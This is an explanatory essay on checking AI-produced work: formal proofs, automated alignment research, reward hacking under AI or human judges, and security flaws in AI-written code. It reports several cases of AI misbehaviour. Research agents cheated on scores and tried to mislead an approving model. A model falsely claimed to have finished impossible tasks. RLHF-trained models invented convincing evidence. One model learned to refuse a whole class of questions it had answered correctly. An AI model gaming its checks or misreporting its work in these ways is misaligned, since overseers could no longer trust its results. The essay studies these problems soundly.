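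Even if the programs that checked Alpöge's proof have no bugs, the statement they checked might not match the real hypothesis. Understanding AI overlooks this when it says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. As of 25 November, Hindustan Times knew of nobody outside the team who had reported confirming the match. James Maynard of Oxford was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

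Checking that the formal statement matches the problem can also take real work. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The result settles only the first half of the prize problem. The company convened five outside physicists, who said after about two weeks that they were satisfied that the Lean code, which has around a million lines, matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

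A written paper and its Lean version can also differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two differ for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the result but not the 166-page written proof that mathematicians have been trying to learn from.

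| Result | Machine check | What outsiders had confirmed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | Lean proof | Mathematicians believe the result, but the code doesn't match the paper |
| The 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for many, not all | No endorsement of the batch |
| Yang–Mills, first half, OpenAI | Lean proof | Five physicists judged that the code matches the problem |
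| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude | Lean proof | Every step is valid, but no outsider had reported checking the statement |
| A stronger Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Lean proof that relies on an unreleased numerical certificate | Nothing yet |

The last result concerns a fluid with no external force acting on it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that nobody outside the team had checked the result.

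Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, had marked the problems "open" because he didn't know of any solutions.

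A proof also cannot establish how a model found it. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent given a single prompt produced nearly all the October results. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. The lack of verification matters a lot to anyone using the results to predict what AI will do next, though it matters little for the mathematics.

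### Experiments with an agreed score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a research problem with a numerical score. The agents had to retrain small language models to reduce one of ten known faults, such as deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and received a score.

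For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the original model on a test that the agents hadn't seen. The methods reduced the faults but didn't remove them. In two runs on sycophancy, for instance, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

Nobody had to repeat this research to judge it, because the score measured the retrained model's behaviour and didn't depend on what the agent said about its method. Public tests already existed for many of the faults, and the agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero, while an ordinary average would have given it 40%. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following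 instructions.

Picking the best of many scores still exaggerates the result. Each winner was the top scorer among roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random measurement error, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Measuring the winner again on the hidden test corrects for this.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. The final check for cheating relied on Claude Opus 4.8, so the count leaves out any cheating it didn't detect.

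The winning methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults those ideas addressed. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

Most of the human checking work went into building and validating the tests. People still have to judge whether the tests measure what matters, because a model that deceives less on a test may still deceive its users. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

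### Papers that needed an expert

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no agreed score. They took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

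The agents did almost all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, although people had to fix one software bug. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when an AI model has become unreliable because new data differ from the data it started with. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". He also found that the agent's alternative detector mostly repeated published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

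The other question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent chose five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and trained models on text typical of each. It measured success mainly by counting words typical of the trait. David Africa, a reviewer of the paper, pointed out that this measure might be circular, since the training could make those words more frequent without giving much control over the trait. The agent had chosen the measure itself, so a high score wouldn't reveal this fault.

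The reviewers didn't have to repeat the agents' experiments, but they had already spent months on the same questions. Nguyen knew from his own work that the internal signals fail, and he recognized the published methods. For most new research, no reviewer with this background exists. Even reviewers who have it need days for a thorough review, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

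Confirming that a paper is good might take even longer, since the reviewer would have to rule out every serious fault. The study can't show how much work that would take, because both papers failed.

AI reviewers spotted many of the same faults. The agents' own review system never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it might reject everything, and an outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. The AI reviews also listed the fatal faults among many minor ones. The agents needed a new approach, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

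The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Still, the faults are specific enough for other experts to judge, and a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

### Can people rely on AI research about AI safety?

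Some researchers hope AI systems will do much of the work of aligning their successors. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If each generation of AI helped align the next, people would have to decide each time whether to trust the research.

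In his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. Experiments resemble ordinary science, which people have long practice in judging. Conceptual work, such as reasoning about how a far more capable system would behave, is closer to philosophy. He hopes that safely automating the experiments would help people with the conceptual work.

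Chen and colleagues' work supports this distinction, but both papers in the Kirgis study were experimental too. Those papers failed because the agents chose poor data and drew conclusions that the results didn't support. Experiments are therefore easy to evaluate only when someone has already decided what to measure and what the result would mean.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, examines what happens when people combine many results. Before releasing a new model, a company needs an overall safety assessment, which the paper defines as an estimate of the probability that the model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Someone has to judge how much each experiment reveals about this, and no test can score that judgement. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes in such judgements, but here the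 company might learn of one only after releasing a dangerous model.

Human research has this problem as well, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why people may miss more errors in research by AI.

Their first reason is that training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that judges miss. The logic is sound, and models sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. But the faults in the Kirgis study weren't well hidden, and Nguyen praised the paper he reviewed for documenting its limitations. In the study by Chen and colleagues, eight of the 39 cheating attempts involved trying to mislead the AI system that approved methods, and none of the eight reached the top three. But we can't tell how many attempts succeed,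 because only those that somebody caught are counted.

**AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for.** For example, an agent running a test might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. The mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code may be a real case, since a mathematician who wrote both would be unlikely to prove the result in two different ways without noticing. Nguyen and Africa found more familiar faults, such as picking convenient data and overstating negative results, which human researchers also do. There is some support for the idea that AI systems make unexpected mistakes, but no evidence that most of their mistakes are of this kind.

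The third reason is that people may be unable to follow the arguments. This has already happened in mathematics, where the physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof didn't claim to fully understand it. They could rely on Lean because somebody had stated the problem exactly. But nobody knows how to write "this model has no hidden goals" as a statement that Lean could check. People could refuse to rely on safety arguments they can't follow, but they might then have to reject the only solution available.

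**Finally, AI systems with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes.** Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is safe, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. If all ten rest on the same assumption and the last nine add no evidence to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, which leaves a 33% chance that it is unsafe.

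I think this is the strongest of the four reasons, because the assessment can be badly wrong even if each paper reports its own uncertainty correctly. There is also some evidence that agents think alike. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. But those agents could read each other's results, and human researchers also follow fashions. Nobody has measured whether AI research is more correlated than human research. People who know about a shared assumption can also allow for it.

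A fifth reason, given in the paper's introduction, is that AI can produce far more research than people can review carefully. The 722 manuscripts illustrate the problem, though many of them at least have Lean proofs. A company could have an AI pick the few most important safety papers for people to read, but it would then have to trust the AI's choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing review methods by having an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and counting how many a second team can find with AI help.

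## Does training make errors harder to see in work that is hard to check?

Bowkis and colleagues warned that the mistakes left in AI research after training could be mostly those that reviewers miss. The same could happen with strategy memos and long analyses, depending on how developers train models to write them.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, each answer gets a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from an automatic test, such as a program that searches a timetable for clashes or compares a maths answer with a key. When no such test exists, the reward has to come from a judge's opinion. People are too slow to score every answer, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate people's ratings. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers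 can also use an ordinary language model as the judge.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls this *verifier's law*, and he expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make training easier:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
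2. Verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to verify many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the solution's real quality.
5. It is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

A timetable meets all five, since a program can count the clashes. The Polish memo meets none if it is checked by how the shops perform. A developer could instead have a judge skim each memo, which would be fast and easy to repeat, but the reward would then depend on how good the memo looks. Wei predicts a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks, so strategy and long analysis should improve more slowly.

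Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. This supports the part of the law about tasks that are easy to verify. It provides little evidence about tasks that are hard to verify, because they rarely become benchmarks.

The law is also about what the developer can check, which may differ from what the user can check. With an answer key, a developer can easily train a model to add 900-digit numbers, but a user without the key still has to redo the sum to check the answer.

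### How a judge selects hidden errors

A judge who misses an error gives the draft the same reward as correct work. In an example with invented numbers, a model is learning to write memos like the Polish one. At first, 60% of its memos are sound, 20% have an obvious error, such as a wrong sum, and 20% have a hidden one, such as an overlooked competitor. The judge accepts every sound memo, 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with hidden errors. Each round of training weights each kind of memo by how often the judge accepts it.

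Out of 1,000 memos, the judge accepts 600 sound ones, 20 with obvious errors and 180 with hidden errors. In the next round, 75% of the memos (600/800) are sound, 2.5% have obvious errors and 22.5% have hidden ones.

| Rounds of training | Sound memos | Wrong memos that the judge catches | Sound memos if the judge also rejects one sound memo in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 18% | 71% |
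| 5 | 84% | 10% | 62% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 48% |

Training with the first judge reduces the share of wrong memos from 40% to 10%. But the judge now catches only a tenth of the wrong memos, down from half, because nearly all the remaining errors are hidden. If the furniture company's director looks for the same things as the judge, her check will also catch a smaller share of the errors than before.

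In the last column, the judge also rejects some sound memos, perhaps because they include doubts. It now accepts 90% of memos with hidden errors and 80% of sound ones. The memos improve at first and then get worse, while the share the judge accepts keeps rising, from 68% to 85%. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning more reward without doing the intended task better.

### An experiment with human evaluators

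In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with real people whether training makes errors harder to see. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Both were trained with rewards that imitated human approval. Reward models scored the story answers, while programs earned rewards by passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own.

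Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
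| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could still pass every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

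A later re-examination casts doubt on how much of this comes from ordinary RLHF. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right, and the model couldn't learn to answer correctly.

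The re-examination repeated the training with the general reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1 and giving both the model and the judge the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no reward hacking. With the cuts to the story restored, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking didn't return, so the original result seems fragile.

The re-examination covered only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, since human evaluators often lack it too. That defence is weak for reading comprehension, because a developer can supply the story. It is stronger for the Polish memo, where the judge would have to score an argument about a market without knowing how the shops will do. The experiment therefore shows that people can become easier to fool when neither the model nor the judge has the information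 needed to find the right answer, but it doesn't show how often commercial training has this effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an assistant before and after RLHF and also found mixed effects. After training, paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, did more harm to people's decisions, while vague weasel words did less. A reader who checks a memo one fact at a time would miss paltering because each fact is true.

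### Newer models and AI judges

Several experiments from 2026 use questions with known answers to measure how a model's accuracy changes when it learns to score well with an imperfect AI judge. Because the judges are AI models, these experiments can't show that a person would be fooled.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, the same pattern as in the table's last column. Without an answer key, the researchers could not have seen this peak or known when to stop training. A model rewarded using the answer key instead of the judge reached 77.3%. Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised the judge-trained model's peak to 74.7% and largely prevented the later decline.

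The gap between approval and correctness can be much larger. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model judge its own answers to school maths problems without letting it reason step by step. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% with training, but only about 20% of the answers were right both before and after. A panel of models from three families, all of which had to agree, also accepted more of the wrong answers after training (55%, up from 44%).

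The gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was about 9 points. The gap can therefore only be small when a strong model does work it usually gets right.

Zhou also found that when the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. This method, re-derivation, works well when two answers either match or don't. If the judge wrote its own memo about Poland, it couldn't compare the two memos so simply.

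Errors that a judge rewards during training may not carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Judges rewarded their own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. The models had mostly memorized individual wrong answers instead of learning a general way to fool the judge.

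The judge's attitude to a whole kind of question did spread. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model then refused 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly, including one about the capital of the Roman Empire. The overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the loss. A model trained on memos might likewise learn to leave out a whole topic that its judge distrusts, and readers would find the omission hard to notice.

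In all eight runs where the judge favoured long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions. If the same is true of memos, general habits such as writing at length are more likely to carry over to the director's memo than any particular error.

### Scoring against a written checklist

Developers can write a *rubric*, a checklist of what a good answer should contain and avoid, instead of asking a judge for an overall opinion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each question and give each a weight. In the simplest version, a judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight.

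A rubric for the Polish memo might give 1.0 for naming the main competitors, 1.0 for stating the expected rent, 0.7 for comparing Poland with another country and 0.9 for avoiding unsupported claims. A memo that meets every item except the last earns 2.7 out of 3.6, or 0.75.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions, using a judge that scored its answers with rubrics. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than when the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best version showed the judge the rubric but let it choose a single overall score. In a separate comparison, the model scored 35.9% when the training rubrics were based on a good reference answer and 32.0% when they were written without one. The method therefore works best when somebody already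 has a good answer, and the director doesn't have one.

A model can also learn to satisfy the rubric while its answers get worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions and had three leading AI models compare its answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

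About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. That may explain the result, because listing what a memo should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

Using a stronger judge helped in medical training. The share of newly rewarded items that all three leading models rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, whereas it rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge. These comparisons still depend on AI judges, and doctors might have weighed completeness against length differently.

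*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on automatic tests mainly exploit loopholes in explicit rules, while models trained on rubrics learn subtler tricks such as flattery, self-praise and wordiness. Flattery and self-praise are harder to detect automatically than the exploitation of explicit rules.

### Does skill carry over from checkable tasks?

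Developers could avoid many of these problems if training on checkable tasks also made models better at strategy and analysis. Some evidence suggests that skills carry over. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks, and the model improved on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The paper concludes that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge. That habit could also help a model write a memo, but all six benchmarks had pass-or-fail scores, so the results don't show whether it would.

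Results across different kinds of task are less consistent. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at maths. Only some were also better at other tasks.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward more directly, using small models. Whatever questions were used in training, an automatic verifier improved open-ended answers only up to a point, and further gains needed a reward model. By contrast, training on chat questions with a reward model improved maths and coding nearly as much as training on maths with a verifier. If larger models behave the same way, developers will still need judges for open-ended work and will still have to deal with the judges' blind spots.

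The best evidence for optimism is that models have improved greatly at professional work judged by experts, as in GDPval. This counts against a strict reading of verifier's law, which implies that models would hardly improve at such work. It doesn't show that the skill came from checkable tasks, because developers can combine rewards for checkable tasks with rewards for work that is hard to check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one study in which the combination worked better than either kind of reward alone.

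GDPval's graders are also imperfect, so the scores they give can rise even if the hidden errors remain. Experts would have to redo the work behind a sample of drafts from older and newer models to find out whether those errors are becoming rarer.

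## Why do some software errors pass every check and appear later?

Hidden errors are easier to count in software than in memos because programmers keep a dated record of every change. Researchers can often use that record years later to work out when a fault entered a program and how long it went unnoticed.

Suppose the furniture company has an AI system write the program that takes orders for its web shop. The program passes 300 tests and goes online. It could still contain all of these errors:

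| What exposes the error | What happens in the web shop |
|---|---|
| A rare input | An order combines a voucher with a part refund, and the total comes out negative |
| Heavy use | Two customers buy the last sofa in the same second, and both orders go through |
| A date | On 29 February the program sets a guarantee to end on the same day next year, which doesn't exist |
| An attacker | Somebody changes a number in the web address and sees another customer's invoice |
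| A later change | The company opens in Poland, and the program adds prices in złoty to prices in euros |

Some software errors pass every check because passing a test shows only that the program works in the case tested. These errors are latent, meaning the program works normally until a particular condition occurs. For example, code that assumes a single currency isn't wrong until the company starts selling in a second one.

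### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the voucher error affects one order in 10,000. If the testers try n random orders, the chance that all of them go through correctly is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/10,000)

Suppose an error in a shop's software affects one order in 10,000. The chance that 300 test orders all miss it is about e^(−0.03), or 97%. But if the shop takes 1,000 orders a day, a customer will run into the error after ten days on average.

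To rule out an error this frequent with 95% confidence, the testers need enough tests that a program containing it would pass them all only 5% of the time. For an error that affects a share p of orders, that means

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

Under the *rule of three*, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out an error that affects one order in 10,000. After 300 clean tests, they can rule out only errors that affect more than about one order in 100.

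A large program can have many rare errors. If it had 20, each affecting a different 1 in 10,000 orders, it would still have a 55% chance of passing 300 random tests. Once online, it would get an average of two orders wrong per day if it handled 1,000 orders daily.

Good testers choose cases deliberately. Someone who thinks of leap years can find the guarantee error with one test, while 30,000 random orders placed in March would all pass. Thinking of the right case therefore often matters more than running many tests. A computer can generate 30,000 orders in minutes, but the testers also need the correct total for each one. If getting those totals takes a second program that calculates prices independently, the testers are again relying on re-derivation.

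### Attackers look for the case that testers missed

The calculation assumes that customers come across errors by accident, so it doesn't apply to attackers, who search for them. Suppose a security flaw is triggered only when someone types one particular sequence of 12 letters. Customers entering 12 random letters 1,000 times a day would take about 260 billion years on average to hit it, but an attacker who can read the code might need only one attempt.

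*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a real flaw of this kind in html-sanitizer, a software library that removes dangerous code from text before a website displays it. The library first removed the dangerous code and then converted unusual versions of characters into standard ones. An attacker could write a command in extra-wide letters and symbols, which the removal step would miss and the conversion would turn into a working command. Ordinary visitors have no reason to write this way. The library's programmers fixed the flaw by moving the conversion to the beginning.

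### Benchmarks that test function and security separately

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from mistakes like this one. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the AI's code with little review. The researchers found open-source projects in which programmers had fixed a security flaw. They went back to the version before the fix, deleted the feature that contained the flaw and asked an AI agent to rewrite that feature. The request described what the feature should do but didn't mention the flaw, though the agents got a general reminder to consider security.

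Each of the 186 tasks has two sets of tests, averaging 67 for function and 3.5 for security. The strongest combination, Claude 4 Sonnet running in a system called SWE-agent, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks and both sets on 11.8%. So 79.3% of its working solutions had the security flaw.

In one task, the agent wrote a password-checking function for Django, a widely used web framework. The function always returned the right result, but it responded faster than it should have for some accounts. An attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist. A test that checks only the result can't detect this.

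Telling the agent which type of flaw to avoid hardly helped. With that information, it solved 15.1% of the tasks securely, and slightly fewer of its solutions worked.

Zhao and colleagues accepted a task only if the original human code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so the 79.3% doesn't mean that four-fifths of all AI-written code is insecure. The human programmers would therefore score 100% for function and 0% for security. The benchmark can't show whether AI writes less secure code than people, because it contains only features that people got wrong the first time. It does show how little functional tests reveal about security, since they missed a real flaw in all 186 cases. Even solutions that pass the security tests may have other flaws, because those tests check only for the one that programmers had already found.

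*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 392 tasks that each involved writing a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. It tested whether the programs worked and then attacked them. The conference version reports that the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs 62% of the time, and that the attacks succeeded on around half of each model's working programs. This is better evidence about new code because the study didn't start from code that people had got wrong, but the models date from early 2025 or before.

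Results from 2026 are better, though still poor. In Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibeBench*, which recreates situations where programmers introduced flaws, the best agent's solutions were correct and secure 23.8% of the time. The security firm Endor Labs also runs newer models on the SusVibes tasks:

| System and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Insecure share of working code |
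|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% | 86% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% | 72% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 57% |

The first two rows come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the rest come from posts that Compagna wrote for the firm in September 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the others. In the spring, Endor Labs said that agents weren't getting better at writing safe code, when the top secure score was 17.3%. The top score has since more than doubled.

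The fourth column matters most to anyone who accepts any code that works. Fable 5.1 fails the functional tests far less often than Sonnet 4 did, and more of its solutions both work and are secure. But out of 100 requests, about 50 of its solutions work and are insecure, compared with about 48 of Sonnet 4's, so the functional tests miss about as many insecure solutions as before.

These scores have some weaknesses. Endor Labs sells tools for securing AI-written code, and it ran each model once per task. The flaws and their fixes are public, so a model may remember the answer. Compagna's scores leave out solutions the firm judged memorized or copied, which lowered Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4%, but that correction depends partly on an AI's judgement. Compagna (2026) gives Fable 5.1 a different secure score, 36.9%, in the later post on Astra, but the difference is too small to matter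 here.

Even a much better secure score wouldn't remove the need to check, because nobody can tell from the outside which solutions are secure, so a reviewer has to read every one. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that reviewing Fable 5.1's solutions would take about $7,800 of human work. Compagna puts the cost of generating them at $672, so the review would cost nearly 12 times as much. The firm behind the review estimate has a commercial interest in making human review look expensive.

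### How long security flaws survive

Human programmers also leave flaws that nobody notices for years. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,914 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser. It measures the time between the change that introduced each flaw and the change that fixed it. The average was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Project averages ranged from 758 days for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to 3,169 days for the network tool Tcpdump. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, averaged 2,602 days.

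The researchers had to estimate the starting date of most of the flaws from the age of the surrounding code. The estimate for a single flaw can be years off. But for 1,171 flaws whose origin was known, the errors largely cancelled out, and the estimated average was only 117 days too long.

Millions of people use Chrome and Firefox every day, so these flaws would be unlikely to last for years if ordinary use exposed them, as it does the voucher error. Most of them probably need an input that nobody sends by accident, or do damage that users can't see.

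The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the share of flaws that programmers have fixed after t days is about

1 − e^(−t/1,501)

This gives a flaw a 22% chance of being fixed within one year, 39% within two and 70% within five. It also means that a flaw still unfixed after five years has the same 22% chance of being fixed in the next year as a new one.

The study includes only flaws that somebody found and fixed, so the true average could be longer. But AI tools that search for old flaws may now be shortening it.

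Reviewing each change as it comes in may not prevent such flaws, because a flaw can build up gradually. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that it takes at least four changes, on average, to introduce a vulnerability. Each change may look harmless to a reviewer who sees it alone.

### What happens to AI-written code in real projects

Three studies from 2026 follow AI-written code after programmers have added it to real projects, and they point in different directions.

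The most favourable result for AI comes from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a survey of 180 million code repositories (projects stored with their full history). For each bug that a person fixed, the researchers checked whether an AI agent had made the previous change to the same file. If AI made 20% of a project's changes and its code were as reliable as everyone else's, an AI change should come just before about 20% of the fixes. In data covering more than 60 million bug fixes, all three agents studied had made the previous change less often than expected. The paper presents this as evidence against the idea that AI changes introduce more defects than human ones.

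But the previous change to a file isn't necessarily the one that caused the bug. Programmers may have edited the file many times since the error entered it, so this method works best for errors that are found quickly. It also counts only fixes made by people, so it leaves out errors that an agent introduced and then repaired. This could matter, because agents' changes mention bug fixes more often than human changes do (1.32 times as often for Claude Code), though people may just give agents a lot of bugs to fix.

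*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares code that was probably AI-generated with similar human-written code. Changes involving AI were smaller and affected less of the program, but they were modified more afterwards. Some of those modifications may have fixed mistakes, and others may have extended features that people liked. The AI code was more secure than the human code in some programming languages and less secure in others.

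Liu (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 AI-written changes in about 6,300 repositories. Liu ran static analysis (software that looks for problems in code without running it) before and after each change. The latest version of the code still contained 22.7% of the problems that AI had introduced. Problems in human-written code also go unfixed, so this figure alone doesn't show that AI code is worse. It is also weak evidence about latent errors, because it covers only problems that an automatic tool can find. Programmers could have found these with little effort at the time, but either didn't look or didn't think they were worth fixing.

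None of these studies could settle whether AI code contains more latent errors, because most of the code is too new. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025. If flaws in their code last as long as those in the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, programmers will have fixed only about a fifth of them after a year. AI code could have twice as many security flaws as human code, or half as many, and most would still be undiscovered. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that the long-term effects on maintenance are poorly understood, because most studies have measured code quality over only a short period.

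### Does a bug cost 100 times more when somebody finds it late?

Programmers often hear that a bug costs up to 100 times more to fix if it isn't found until late in a project. The reasoning is plausible, since one wrong sentence in the plan for a web shop could lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code that somebody has to rewrite.

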